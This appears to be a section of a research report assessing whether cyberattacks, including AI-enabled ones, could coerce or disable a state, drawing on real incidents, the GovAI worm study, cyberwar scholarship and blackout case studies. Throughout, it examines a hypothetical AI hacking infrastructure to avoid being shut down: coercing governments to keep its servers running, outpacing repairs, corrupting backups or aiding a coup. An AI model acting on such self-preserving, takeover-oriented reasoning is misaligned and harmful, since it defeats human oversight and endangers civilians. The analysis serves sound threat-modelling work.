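There is good evidence that states have prepared for more disruption than they have caused. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes a years-long campaign against American power companies and federal agencies. Britain's cyber agency has warned that hostile states are placing footholds in hospitals and in power, water and finance systems, according to *UK Critical Infrastructure Hit by 200 State-Linked Cyber Incidents, NCSC Warns* (Particle.news). There is no public sign that the hackers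 in the American case turned anything off, so we don't know what would have happened if they had tried.

The record is also incomplete. Experts told Stevenson (*Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, 2026) that changing disclosure rules and missing records make it impossible to calculate the overall increase in attacks. Some sabotage may have been mistaken for accidents, and the reverse also happens. Venezuela's government blamed American hackers for a huge blackout in 2019, but most experts blamed a fire and decaying equipment (RUSI, *Layered Ambiguity*).

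For these reasons, the most disruptive known attacks are a lower bound on what states could do. It is much harder to say how far above them the real limit lies. The best evidence comes from countries at war, which had less reason to hold back.

Russia has bombed Ukrainian power stations for years despite the harm to civilians, so it would have had every reason to let its hackers keep Ukraine's electricity off for weeks if they could. The security company Mandiant found that they did cause one power cut in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes, but missiles and drones have done nearly all of the damage. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in December 2026, while strikes were causing long blackouts in Kyiv, hackers put a propaganda image on the local electricity company's website. A pro-Russian activist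 alliance claimed the attack, so this wasn't the best that Russia could do, but it fits the wider pattern of hackers adding little to the disruption caused by explosives.

Russia's limited results have other possible explanations. Ukraine has had years of practice and a lot of foreign help. Russia may be saving its best footholds for a war with NATO. It may also prefer missiles, which work quickly and need less preparation. An AI without missiles wouldn't have that option and might put far more effort into hacking than Russia has, so we shouldn't treat Russia's results as the limit of what determined hackers could achieve.

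Iran had even less reason for restraint in 2026, after the bombing campaign killed its supreme leader. Its hackers apparently responded by attacking a medical company, water utilities, a small power plant and refrigerators. The attacks caused real harm but came nowhere near stopping the war. Iran's hackers are less capable than those of the leading states, so these attacks are weak evidence of what the United States or China could do.

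The American operations are the hardest to judge because the United States has kept the details secret. It has some of the world's best hackers and was using force anyway, so restraint can't explain much. Even with months to prepare, its commanders seem to have used hacking to make the bombing easier. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CyberScoop that a cyberattack is "reversible, so it's temporary". RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* raises the possibility that cyberattacks are mainly useful for enabling a first strike.

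The attacks in Poland are the best case for telling whether hackers held back or failed. At the large heating plant, they tried to destroy data in the middle of winter, and security software stopped them. At the wind and solar farms, they had enough access to risk interrupting the electricity supply, but it continued. They may have chosen not to interrupt it, or not known how.

The restraint argument is a reason to expect worse damage than any on record, but not unlimited damage. A leading state that had prepared for years could probably black out several regions at once, perhaps for days, which would be far worse than the Ukrainian blackouts. Keeping a whole country without power for months would require widespread destruction of equipment, which no attacker is known to have achieved by hacking, even in wartime.

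### How AI could change the risk from worms

Worms are the easiest way to exceed the record, because they need no preparation at each site. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, estimate how much AI could add to the risk from worms that damage data, like NotPetya and the earlier WannaCry.

The main obstacle to making such a worm is getting an "elite exploit", one that spreads without any action by the user, gives the attacker extensive control of the machine, and works against widely used software. The 2017 worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, both used elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group of hackers had leaked. Both worms appeared within about two months of the leak, which suggests that the exploits were the missing part and the rest of the work was much easier.

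GovAI's model multiplies the number of attackers who could make a worm, their willingness to release it, and the damage it would do. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Both attacks could have been much worse, plausibly costing around $100 billion in the worst case. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had meant to limit the damage to Ukraine.

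They then surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records in each round. The survey compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. It assumed that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards.

In the second world, the respondents' median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 was about three times as high. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. In the model, expected damage from the first major worm rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. These damage figures are averages over many possible years, most of which would have no major worm.

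Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that these numbers are rough. The sample was small, and respondents disagreed a lot about how willing states would be to release worms and how capable middling hackers are. The survey also ended in January 2026, before Claude Mythos showed how quickly AI was improving at writing exploits. The median expert had expected AI to reach the survey's threshold in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

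According to the report, AI mainly changes who could launch a worm. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or millions of computers. Better security then made this much harder, and in recent years states have carried out the major attacks. AI could let individuals launch such worms again, including people who wouldn't be deterred by the threat of retaliation, and an AI acting for itself might not be deterred either.

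The human-team limit doesn't rule out such a worm, because human teams have already developed the necessary exploits. An AI that matched them could probably cause a disaster on the scale of NotPetya, and perhaps one ten times larger. But $100 billion in damage is less than 0.1% of the world's annual economic output. The worms in GovAI's model also destroy data, which victims can often restore.

Releasing a worm would also be risky for an AI, because a worm that spread as uncontrollably as NotPetya could wipe the computers the AI was running on.

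## Whether cyberattacks can coerce or defeat a state

An attack can do enormous damage without getting the attacker what it wants. Germany bombed London for months in 1940 and 1941, and Britain kept fighting. Strategy scholars have disagreed for about thirty years over whether hacking could win a conflict between states. Nearly all of them had human attackers in mind, so we need to check their arguments before applying them to an AI.

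It helps to separate three aims. Suppose a country wants a province that belongs to its neighbour.

A state that wants a neighbour's province could have its hackers black out the neighbour's capital and threaten to continue until the neighbour hands the province over. This is *coercion*, the use of threats or harm to make an opponent who could still resist choose not to. The neighbour's army is intact, so the plan works only if the neighbour's government decides that keeping the province isn't worth the blackouts.

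The hackers could instead shut down the neighbour's radar for an hour while bombers cross the border. In that case, the air force defeats the neighbour with the hackers' help.

Or they could try to use hacking alone, without sending bombers, to leave the neighbour's government and army unable to resist at all. Only this would be decisive hacking, and someone would still have to take the province.

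Success at one of these aims is poor evidence about the others. For example, American hackers may have made it easier to capture Venezuela's president, but that is only weak evidence that they could have removed him by themselves.

### The case against cyberwar

The sceptics' best-known slogan, *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, is the title of a 2012 article by the political scientist Thomas Rid, who later expanded it into a book. Rid started from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who defined war as the use of force to compel an enemy. On Rid's reading, an act of war must be at least potentially violent, be a means to an end, and have a political purpose. He found no cyberattack that met all three conditions, and he classed politically motivated attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which states practised long before they had computers.

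This is partly an argument about the word "war". If an AI left everybody unable to act, humanity would be disempowered whether or not anyone called it a war. But Rid's definition does point to a real limit. Hacking can hurt people only through machines, so how much violence a hacker can do depends on what the victim has put under the control of computers.

Gartzke, in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), is more interested in what an attacker would gain. He complains that forecasts of cyberwar describe what hackers could break without explaining how breaking it would help them. His argument about attackers who simply strike, without making any threats, goes roughly like this:

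1. The damage from hacking is usually temporary.
2. Temporary damage doesn't change the balance of power for long unless somebody takes advantage of it.
3. Taking advantage of it normally requires soldiers, ships or aircraft.
4. So hacking mostly helps countries that already have strong armed forces.

American officials have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", but Gartzke thinks the comparison undermines their warning. In 1941, Japan crippled much of the American Pacific fleet and spent the following months conquering South-East Asia. The raid made sense only because Japan had an army and navy ready to exploit the damage, and the United States still rebuilt its fleet and won.

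Gartzke's first premise, that hacking does no lasting damage, matters most. If hackers could cause a blackout that lasted for years, they might not need anyone to follow up the attack. The attacks on record support this premise, but they can't prove that it will always hold.

For a hacker's threat to work, the victim has to believe that the attack will come and that it will hurt. The obvious way to prove this is to reveal the weakness that the attack would use, but then the victim can fix it. Anonymity protects hackers from retaliation, but Gartzke argues that it also makes it hard for victims to give in, because they don't know whom to surrender to.

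*Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023) points out that coercion is difficult with any tool. The coercer has to make its demand clear, have the means and the will to carry out its threat, and make defiance worse for the victim than compliance. It also has to convince the victim that complying will stop the harm. Sanctions and bombing often fail too, so a failed attempt to coerce by hacking doesn't show that hacking is uniquely weak. Lonergan and Poznansky still think hacking is worse than most tools for coercion, because its effects are usually mild and reversible.

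Ukraine has been the longest test of whether cyberattacks can coerce or defeat a state. In *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, Wilde (2024) distinguishes "counterforce" attacks on an enemy's military from "countervalue" attacks on things that civilians depend on. Most Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine have been countervalue, and Wilde argues that they backfired because Ukrainians became more determined, foreign supporters sent more technical help, and the country got better at running digital services under attack.

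Wilde sees the same pattern in the history of bombing. The political scientist Robert Pape studied more than thirty air campaigns and found that harm to civilians hardly ever made their governments give in. In recent surveys in the United States, Britain and Israel, cyberattacks on civilian targets made people more angry than anxious.

This is good evidence that Russia's hackers failed to coerce Ukraine. It is harder to say how much their attacks strengthened Ukrainian resolve, because Russia was also invading the country. The attacks were also fairly short, so they can't show how people would respond if hackers kept the power off for months.

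### How Maschmeyer tested the trilemma

Maschmeyer tries to explain why hacking achieves so little by pointing to a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Maschmeyer treats hacking as a form of *subversion*, which means secretly getting into a system that somebody else runs and turning it against them. A spy who takes a factory job to wreck the machines does much the same thing. The spy doesn't own the machines, knows only some of them well, and loses access if discovered.

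Maschmeyer argues that a hacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the others, a problem he calls the *subversive trilemma*. *Speed* depends on the time between starting an operation and producing an effect. *Intensity* combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are. *Control* is how well the attacker commands both the system and the consequences. A hacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. Breaking into more systems gives more people a chance to notice. Avoiding mistakes and discovery takes time, and usually means attacking fewer or less sensitive targets.

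He tested the trilemma on five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. Ukraine should have been an easy target for Russia. The two countries had close ties of language and culture, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many Ukrainian plants used Russian technology. One group, Sandworm, carried out four of the operations and could learn from its mistakes. If the trilemma limited Russian hackers even here, it would probably limit most attackers elsewhere.

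Maschmeyer interviewed 23 people in Ukraine and studied forensic reports and leaked emails. He judged the hackers' control over an operation by whether the victim discovered it early, whether it had the intended effect, how quickly the victim reversed that effect, and whether it harmed anyone the hackers hadn't meant to harm.

| Operation | Time taken | Effect | What limited its value to Russia |
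|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | The hackers overlooked the backups |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | Blackout of up to 6 hours | Engineers switched to manual control |
| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Blackout of 75 minutes | The hackers sent commands to the wrong addresses |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Perhaps 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | It spread out of control and led to sanctions |
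| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets hit, with reversible damage | It was too small to matter |

None of the operations did well on speed, intensity and control at once. The most convincing comparison is between NotPetya and BadRabbit, because Sandworm used largely the same code for both. For BadRabbit, Sandworm made the damage reversible and removed the automatic spreading. BadRabbit took twice as long as NotPetya and reached a tiny fraction as many targets.

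Only NotPetya measurably weakened Ukraine, reducing its economic output in 2017 by about 0.5%. But Ukraine kept moving closer to the European Union, the outcome Russia most wanted to prevent. In a summary for the Modern War Institute, Maschmeyer distinguishes an attack's impact from its value to the attacker. NotPetya had a large impact, but much of it was accidental and some harmed Russia.

Five operations by one country against one victim are a small sample. The theory is also rather hard to disprove, because Maschmeyer can attribute a fast attack's failure to haste and a slow one's to ambition. The hackers who attacked the Kyiv substation took longer than any of the others and still got the addresses wrong. As Maschmeyer acknowledges, none of the cases tested his prediction about what happens when attackers increase speed alone. The trilemma is therefore more useful as a guide to what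 tends to go wrong than as a universal law.

### Replies to the sceptics

In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, Healey (2022) accepts that the trade-offs are real but thinks Maschmeyer underestimates what hackers can achieve despite them. A single operation can reach a huge number of victims. The SolarWinds hackers gained access to 18,000 organisations through one company and exploited more than a hundred of them. Healey also thinks that states have held back, and that AI may help attackers more than defenders, because only the richest organisations can afford the best defences.

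Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that an attack with more victims is harder to control and may not serve any particular goal. He asked what Russia would gain by shutting down the internet, since that would hurt Russia too. He argued that hackers who stopped holding back would face more severe versions of the same trade-offs between speed, intensity and control. Unlike a bomb, a hack may fail as soon as the victim finds out about it. He expected AI to shift these trade-offs but not remove them.

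Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine has partly tested Healey's point about restraint, and Russian hackers still added little to the damage. Healey wrote in 2013 that cyberattacks were either widespread but brief or long-lasting but narrow, which still fairly describes the known attacks.

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think that states gain by constantly exploiting one another's computers, and that coercion and war are both the wrong models of cyber conflict. According to their "cyber persistence theory", states steal designs, money and information in amounts too small to start a war. Over the years, these gains can shift the balance of power without any state having to threaten a victim or persuade it to give in.

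North Korea's thefts fit this theory well because they have helped pay for missiles without provoking an attack. Maschmeyer found no similar build-up of gains from Russia's disruptive operations in Ukraine, though five operations may be too few to reveal one. The theory is most useful for understanding hacking to gather resources, where small gains can add up if victims tolerate each one. It applies less to the shutdown case, in which governments have already discovered the AI and decided to stop it.

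Some former officials expect much worse attacks. In Axios' *The Big One* (February 2026), seven former officials and security experts described their worries. Leon Panetta, a former American defence secretary, said AI tools would be powerful enough to "paralyze a country". Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, was sure that an attack on an unprecedented scale was coming, perhaps within one to five years.

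Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expected a big attack to hit a few targets or a single industry, because he thought it would make no sense for an attacker to use up its best capabilities on everything at once. That is a good reason to expect restraint from a state that has to think about its next conflict, but it applies less well to an AI that governments are about to switch off.

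Panetta's phrase also doesn't specify how long the country would be paralysed. A country paralysed for a week may recover and retaliate, in which case the attacker hasn't defeated it.

### Whether AI removes the trade-offs

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, make the fullest case that AI will turn hacking into a strategic weapon. They argue that the trilemma comes from a shortage of human labour, which limits how many targets a team can study, how many exploits it can write and how many footholds it can maintain. AI could monitor thousands of footholds, adapt when a victim changes its software, and replace any exploit that defenders discover.

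Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that there is no complete public example of an AI-enabled strategic campaign. Their best example of a state getting close is Israel. Hackers linked to Israel disabled most of Iran's petrol stations in 2021 and did so again in 2023, after Iran had had two years to improve its defences. But most of the evidence about Israel's use of AI concerns intelligence and the choice of bombing targets, so AI may have had little to do with these attacks. Bahrami and colleagues also acknowledge that the attacks have not led to any confirmed change in Iran's behaviour. Both lead authors work for AI security companies, which is a reason for some caution about their forecast.

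We can test their explanation by asking which of the Ukrainian operations would have gone better with unlimited skilled labour.

Several of these attacks probably would have been more effective if an AI had carried them out. An AI with time to check its work might well have noticed that it was sending commands to the wrong addresses in Kyiv. It might also have found the election commission's backups. Before the 2015 blackout, the hackers spent about fourteen months learning how to operate the power companies' equipment. Many copies of an AI could do much of that studying at once.

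More hackers wouldn't have solved every problem, though. In 2015, the hackers caused the blackout they wanted and then wiped the companies' computers to slow repairs, but no number of hackers could have stopped an engineer from closing a switch by hand.

Victims can also spoil an attack by accident, because the attacker depends on machines that other people control. Shortly before the NotPetya attack, the Ukrainian company whose software the hackers used to spread it sent its customers a clean update, which apparently surprised the hackers.

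An attacker with more labour can lower the risk of discovery by being more careful, but every additional victim is another chance to get caught. Judging by Irregular's tests, AI has improved much less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. Discovery doesn't always end an operation, though. All the power companies attacked in 2015 had noticed the intrusion months earlier, and none of them acted on it.

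So the trilemma still applies, but less strongly. AI should make attacks quicker and less prone to error, which would let attackers do more damage without losing control. They would still depend on the victim's machines, which matters most when the victim knows about the attack and is fighting back.

Defenders will have AI too. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, an American military research agency, AI systems found 86% of the flaws planted in a large body of software and fixed 68%. Bahrami and colleagues, who describe the competition, still expect attackers to benefit more for now, because companies and governments adopt new tools slowly and attackers don't have to follow procurement rules.

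Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that there is a single answer to how AI will affect the balance between attack and defence. He collected nine arguments that hacking favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 other claims about cyber conflict, then considered how AI might affect each one. He found 44 likely effects, some of which help attackers and some defenders, but describes these judgements as preliminary.

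Several of the attacker's advantages on Lohn's list depend on what the hacking is for. Attackers usually need only one success, and they can choose their victims, timing and goals. A thief has all of these advantages, but the AI in the shutdown case has few or none of them.

Some of the defenders' advantages would also shrink. Lohn's list includes that defenders outnumber attackers and that attacks take time, and an AI with many fast copies could change both. So we can't assume that AI favours defenders in the shutdown case, but we also can't infer from attackers' success against targets they chose how they would do against all of their opponents at once.

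### Whether an AI would need to coerce anyone

An AI that could disable its opponents wouldn't need them to agree to anything, so it wouldn't have to identify itself, make a credible threat, or promise to stop. The evidence that hacking is bad at coercion is strong, but it has little bearing on an AI with this aim. Neither does Gartzke's point that attackers often have nothing to gain. A state with no army ready to invade may see no benefit in wrecking a rival's computers, but an AI might benefit if those computers were about to be used to shut it down.

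An AI that couldn't disable everyone might try coercion because it seemed easier. For example, it might threaten to black out several cities unless a government left the AI's servers running.

In one respect, an AI could make such threats better than human hackers can. Bahrami and colleagues point out that an attacker who keeps finding new flaws can reveal one as proof and still have others to use. But the AI would have serious trouble convincing a government that giving in would end the threats. If the government left the servers running, the AI could grow stronger and make a bigger demand the following month. A government that understood this would have good reason to accept a lot of damage now rather than give in. Governments don't always reason this clearly in a crisis, so an AI might win some temporary concessions.

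The AI would also have to survive the response to its attacks. Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, told Axios that the United States wouldn't necessarily limit its response to cyberspace. An AI is harder to deter than a state because it has no cities or citizens to protect, but it depends on data centres that people can destroy.

Wilde's findings also suggest that an attack that hurt civilians but left their government working could endanger the AI by making a shutdown of data centres more likely. Shutting down large numbers of data centres would be extremely expensive, and many people would oppose it if the threat seemed uncertain, but they might change their minds after an AI had cut off their heating.

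An AI would also have to be careful not to break the networks and electricity supply it needs to keep running. Maschmeyer asked what Russia would gain from shutting down the internet, and it is even harder to see what such an AI would gain.

### Without an army to follow up

Gartzke's argument about follow-up applies more strongly to an AI than to most states. In the shutdown case, the AI has no means of exploiting a temporary advantage the way Japan did, so it would have to make the damage last.

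Bahrami and colleagues suggest how it might do this. They compare how fast an attacker breaks things with how fast people can repair them. If the attacker is faster, the damage accumulates, and a series of temporary faults can have the same effect as permanent destruction.

Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Suppose a country has 1,000 electrical substations, an AI disables 50 a day, and engineers restore 30 a day. The number out of action is:

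substations out = (50 − 30) × days

After ten days, 200 substations are out. If the AI can disable the restored ones again, all 1,000 will be out after about seven weeks, and the engineers will never catch up.

But suppose the engineers disconnect each substation from the network when they restore it, and run it by hand from then on. The AI runs out of new targets on day 20, when 400 substations are still out, and the engineers restore the last of them on day 34. Although the AI attacks at the same speed as before, it now causes about a month of severe outages instead of a permanent collapse.

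A cyberattack's power to coerce or defeat a state depends crucially on whether people can restore services in a form the attacker can't reach. Ukrainian engineers could, partly because their Soviet-era equipment was designed for manual operation. More automated grids may have fewer manual controls and fewer people who know how to use them. Other services, such as card payments, may have no manual version that can handle the same volume.

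The AI could also try to break equipment beyond repair. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator with a cyberattack, in the Aurora test. The attack needed a special setup against one machine, and nobody has shown they could repeat it across a grid. If an AI could, recovery might take years, because large transformers are slow to replace. Bahrami and colleagues also suggest that an AI might spend weeks quietly corrupting a victim's backups, so that restoring them wouldn't help. This could make data loss permanent, although backups kept offline would be much harder to corrupt.

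An AI could instead work with people who already have an army, such as a government or a group of officers planning a coup. Its hacking would then only have to weaken the other side. Disrupting an opponent's communications for a few hours might be enough, and skilled human teams can sometimes do that already. Gartzke claims that hacking mostly helps those who are already strong, which suggests that an AI's hacking would be most dangerous in support of people who have troops.

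The sceptics' conclusion that hacking can't defeat a state still looks right for an AI acting alone, but it depends on the state being able to recover. They had less reason to examine that condition because human attackers have rarely tried to keep a whole country from recovering. If an AI did try, the outcome would depend less on how it first broke in than on how long people could keep organising repairs while their computers and communications were failing.

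## How societies function through long blackouts and loss of communications

"Disabling a society" could mean at least three things, and each would take a different amount of damage.

*Hardship* means people go without heat, water or medical care, and some die, but governments and other institutions keep working. In a *collapse of order*, the authorities can no longer protect people or get essentials to them, and violence and looting become common. *Loss of collective action* means the people who could stop the attacker can't find out what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out.

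To disempower humanity, hacking would have to leave people unable to act collectively. This could happen without the rest of a social collapse, although it is usually imagined as the last stage of one. For example, a well-fed country could fail to act because its leaders couldn't reach anyone. Conversely, a city could descend into looting while engineers a hundred miles away were still able to disconnect a data centre.

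### What happened in real blackouts

Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's electricity grid on 20 September 2017, and all 3.3 million residents lost power. Reconnecting every customer whose building could safely receive power took about 11 months, according to *Puerto Rico Electricity Grid Recovery* (2019), a report by the US government's auditor, the GAO. By one estimate, reported by Utility Dive, this was the world's second-largest blackout as of 2018, measured by the total hours customers went without power. The largest followed a typhoon in the Philippines.

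The storm also knocked out 85% of the island's mobile phone towers, according to *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*. Hospitals had generators but struggled to get fuel, and a large children's hospital ran out of diesel several times a week. A month after the storm, only 9 of 68 hospitals had grid power again, and about half of residents had lost their water or sanitation services (*Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*).

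The first official death toll from Hurricane Maria was 64, which left out most people who died indirectly, for example because they couldn't get medical care. A study for the Puerto Rican government later raised the figure to 2,975, and a review of several estimates arrived at 3,000 to 3,500, as *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* explains. These higher figures are about 0.1% of the population and include people killed by the storm itself. People queued for hours for supplies and relied on neighbours or government aid, but order did not generally collapse.

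Texas had a much shorter blackout in February 2021. Extreme cold shut down power stations and gas supplies, and the grid operator cut off more than four million homes and businesses, some of them for days. The power cuts then stopped some of the equipment that supplied gas to the power stations, which made the shortage worse. The state counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold, and other estimates are much higher.

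The blackout of 28 April 2025 covered almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, where more than 50 million people live. Trains stopped, phone networks failed and shops could take only cash. Nearly everyone had electricity again by the next morning. The authorities linked only a few deaths to it, including those of a Spanish family apparently poisoned by fumes from their generator.

Ukraine is the most useful case because an intelligent enemy has been trying to stop it from recovering. Russia has bombed the grid repeatedly since October 2022. Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes between September and late November 2026, or about a dozen a day (ABC News, *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter*, 2026). The year's largest attack on the energy system came on 3 November (Culverwell, *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest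 mass attack*, 2026).

Later that month, almost 700,000 families had no power, and repairs around Kyiv were taking four days while the strikes continued (Mukhina, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*, 2026). Only a third of the country's transformers had physical shielding. By 25 November, some regions had no electricity for up to 16 hours a day (LB.ua, *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки*, 2026).

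Ukraine copes partly by rationing electricity, with the grid operator cutting off homes on a schedule to save power for essential facilities. A military analyst told ABC News that Russian strikes were overwhelming the country's ability to repair the damage. Yet Ukraine could still strike back, and President Zelenskyy said its attacks had disabled more than half of Russia's oil refining capacity. So a country can still be organised enough to attack its enemy after years of electricity shortages, even while that enemy keeps destroying its repairs.

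### What fails first

Germany's parliament asked its technology assessment office what would happen if several German states lost power for at least two weeks. *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2010) describes the consequences for each service.

| Time since the power failed | What stops working |
|---|---|
| Minutes | Landline phones, electric trains, petrol pumps, cash machines; mobile networks overload |
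| 2 to 8 hours | Radio stations used by police and fire crews, once their batteries run out |
| 1 day | Many farm generators, most surgeries and pharmacies, some care homes and dialysis centres |
| 2 to 3 days | Backup power for the federal government's own networks and for most food warehouses |
| Several days | Food in shops, many bank branches, the supply of cash |
| 1 week | Most medical care, unless help arrives from outside |

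Petermann and colleagues concluded that such a blackout would be a "national catastrophe" and that mobilising every available resource could only reduce the harm. They expected many people to die by the end of the first week.

The timeline is persuasive because one failure leads to another. A hospital with a generator, medicine and staff still needs diesel, a lorry to deliver it, and someone to tell the driver where to go. Germany had large fuel reserves in tanks that could fill lorries by gravity, without pumps. The difficulty was deciding who needed the fuel most and delivering it when the phones were dead. Puerto Rico's hospitals had the same problem.

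Puerto Rico's blackout is also some reason to doubt the most pessimistic reading. Much of the island went without power for far longer than two weeks and many people died, but most survived and the government kept functioning. But Germany's blackout would affect many more people at once, and a winter blackout would be more dangerous there than in the Caribbean.

Petermann and colleagues' account of failing batteries is better supported than any prediction that order would collapse, because we know less about how people would behave. They expected some people to become aggressive and others to become more helpful, and thought that common assumptions about panic and apathy were largely questionable. They wanted more research on how much help the public could provide.

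### How people keep going

Most of the longest-lasting services are simple. Battery-powered radios can receive broadcasts for days, and amateur radio operators need very little electricity to send messages. People can exchange news at fire stations and town halls, and vans with loudspeakers can make announcements. Germany also had 5,200 emergency wells. These services would keep some people alive and informed, but a loudspeaker van can't coordinate fuel deliveries across several states.

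Engineers can operate some equipment by hand, as they did after the cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid. Doing this for weeks requires enough trained engineers, fuel to get them to each site, and a way to tell them what the rest of the grid is doing. If two engineers reconnect their areas at the wrong moment, they may cause another blackout.

Restarting a completely dead grid, called a black start, is harder still. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers begin with a few that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric ones. They use these to start other stations, restore power to small areas, and carefully join the areas together. Spain and Portugal did this overnight, with help from power lines to France and Morocco. Texas didn't have to, but its grid came within five minutes of total collapse, and many of the generators it kept for a black start were having trouble in the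 cold.

How quickly a power grid can restart depends heavily on whether its equipment is damaged. In August 2003, a large part of the north-eastern United States lost power, and most of the area had it back within two days. William Graham, a physicist who later testified to Congress about threats to the grid, said protective devices had worked properly and nothing in the power system was damaged (reported in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009)). If a hacker disabled those devices first, or interfered with the restart, recovery could take much longer.

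### Losing communications

People can lose communications without losing power. In January 2022, a volcanic eruption cut the undersea cable connecting Tonga, a Pacific country of about 100,000 people, to the rest of the world. The country had almost no contact with the outside world for several days, until satellite links restored limited service. The government sent boats to outlying islands to find out what had happened there. A repair ship from Papua New Guinea reconnected the main island after five weeks, but some outer islands waited about a year and a half for their own cable.

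Iran's government deliberately cut off a much larger population. On 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began their attacks, it disconnected most of the country's 90 million people from the global internet for 88 days. Access fell to about 1% of its pre-war level, according to SBS (2026). Phone lines also went dead at times, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026).

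Iran kept functioning partly because it had a separate domestic network, which was slow and heavily censored but let banks and delivery services continue (The National (2026)). Some people relied on landlines, and the government sold internet access to approved businesses, according to DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026). The communications minister put the direct cost at $35.7 million a day, while independent estimates cited by NIAC, an Iranian-American organisation, were $70 million to $80 million. Over 88 days, these daily costs would total roughly $3 billion to $7 billion. The shutdown destroyed many small businesses but didn't stop Iran from fighting or agreeing to a ceasefire.

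Iran's shutdown is only modest evidence that a government could survive an attack on its communications, because Iran chose which services to keep and a hostile AI would presumably attack the ones the government needed most.

Iran's rulers evidently believed that cutting communications makes it harder for people to organise. They imposed an earlier 20-day shutdown in January, during a crackdown on nationwide protests in which thousands died. The protesters did not bring down the government, but we can't tell how much the shutdown contributed to this and how much the killing did.

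Satellites make it harder to cut off communications completely. In September, an Iranian deputy minister said that if Starlink satellite internet became widespread in Iran, the state could no longer shut down the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead (Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). Even that might not work for long, since a satellite terminal can run on a battery or solar panel. An attacker who wanted to isolate people would have to disable cables, phone networks, satellites and radio, which have different owners and use different equipment.

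### The claim that 90% of Americans could die

The best-known pessimistic estimate comes from a debate about nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion high above a country produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. The US Congress set up the EMP Commission, chaired by Graham, to study the danger.

At a hearing in July 2008, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described the then-unpublished novel *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack shuts down the country's infrastructure and 90% of Americans are dead a year later. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range", but added that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country with 300 million people. He reasoned that about 10% of the population, or 30 million people, could survive in a basically rural economy.

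People later gave the figure more authority than this exchange supports. In an article quoted by Physics Today, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, and Peter Pry, who served on the Commission, wrote that the Commission had "estimated" that up to 90% could die. Critics replied that the number came from a novel.

Pry rejected this in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* (2019). He cited a 2004 hearing at which commissioners had discussed the possibility that two-thirds or more of Americans would die, so he was right that the idea of mass death predated the 2008 exchange. But the passages he quotes from the Commission's reports contain no such percentage. Their claim that "many people may ultimately die" for lack of basic necessities is easier to defend.

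Both estimates start from the number of people the United States supported before it depended on electricity, so the result depends on the date chosen. The 1922 population of about 110 million would imply that two-thirds of today's population would die, while Graham's rural economy of 30 million people would imply that 90% would.

Modern Americans have better medical knowledge than Americans did in 1922. They also have stocks of fuel and machinery. But they have lost the horses, small farms and coal-fired equipment that fed people then, so the country might now support fewer people without electricity than it did in 1922.

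Several critics doubt that an EMP attack would do so much damage. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, found that the effects would be local and quickly repaired, a conclusion that Pry dismissed as "junk science". The physicist Richard Garwin and Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, doubted that a small nuclear weapon could produce as strong a pulse as the Commission claimed. AlterNet's *The Next Fake Threat* (2005) adds that a huge American test in 1962 knocked out only about 1% of the streetlights on the Hawaiian island of Oahu.

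These objections are not very relevant to hacking, because a hacker would damage the grid in a different way. We need to know how many people would die if the power stayed off across the whole country for a year. A death rate of 90% would be about a thousand times Puerto Rico's, but ships kept bringing Puerto Rico food. With no repairs, imports or way to move food from farms to cities, deaths in the tens of millions seem possible. The 90% figure is still a guess about a situation no modern country has experienced, and it depends on the assumption that people would restore very little in twelve months.

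### Help from outside

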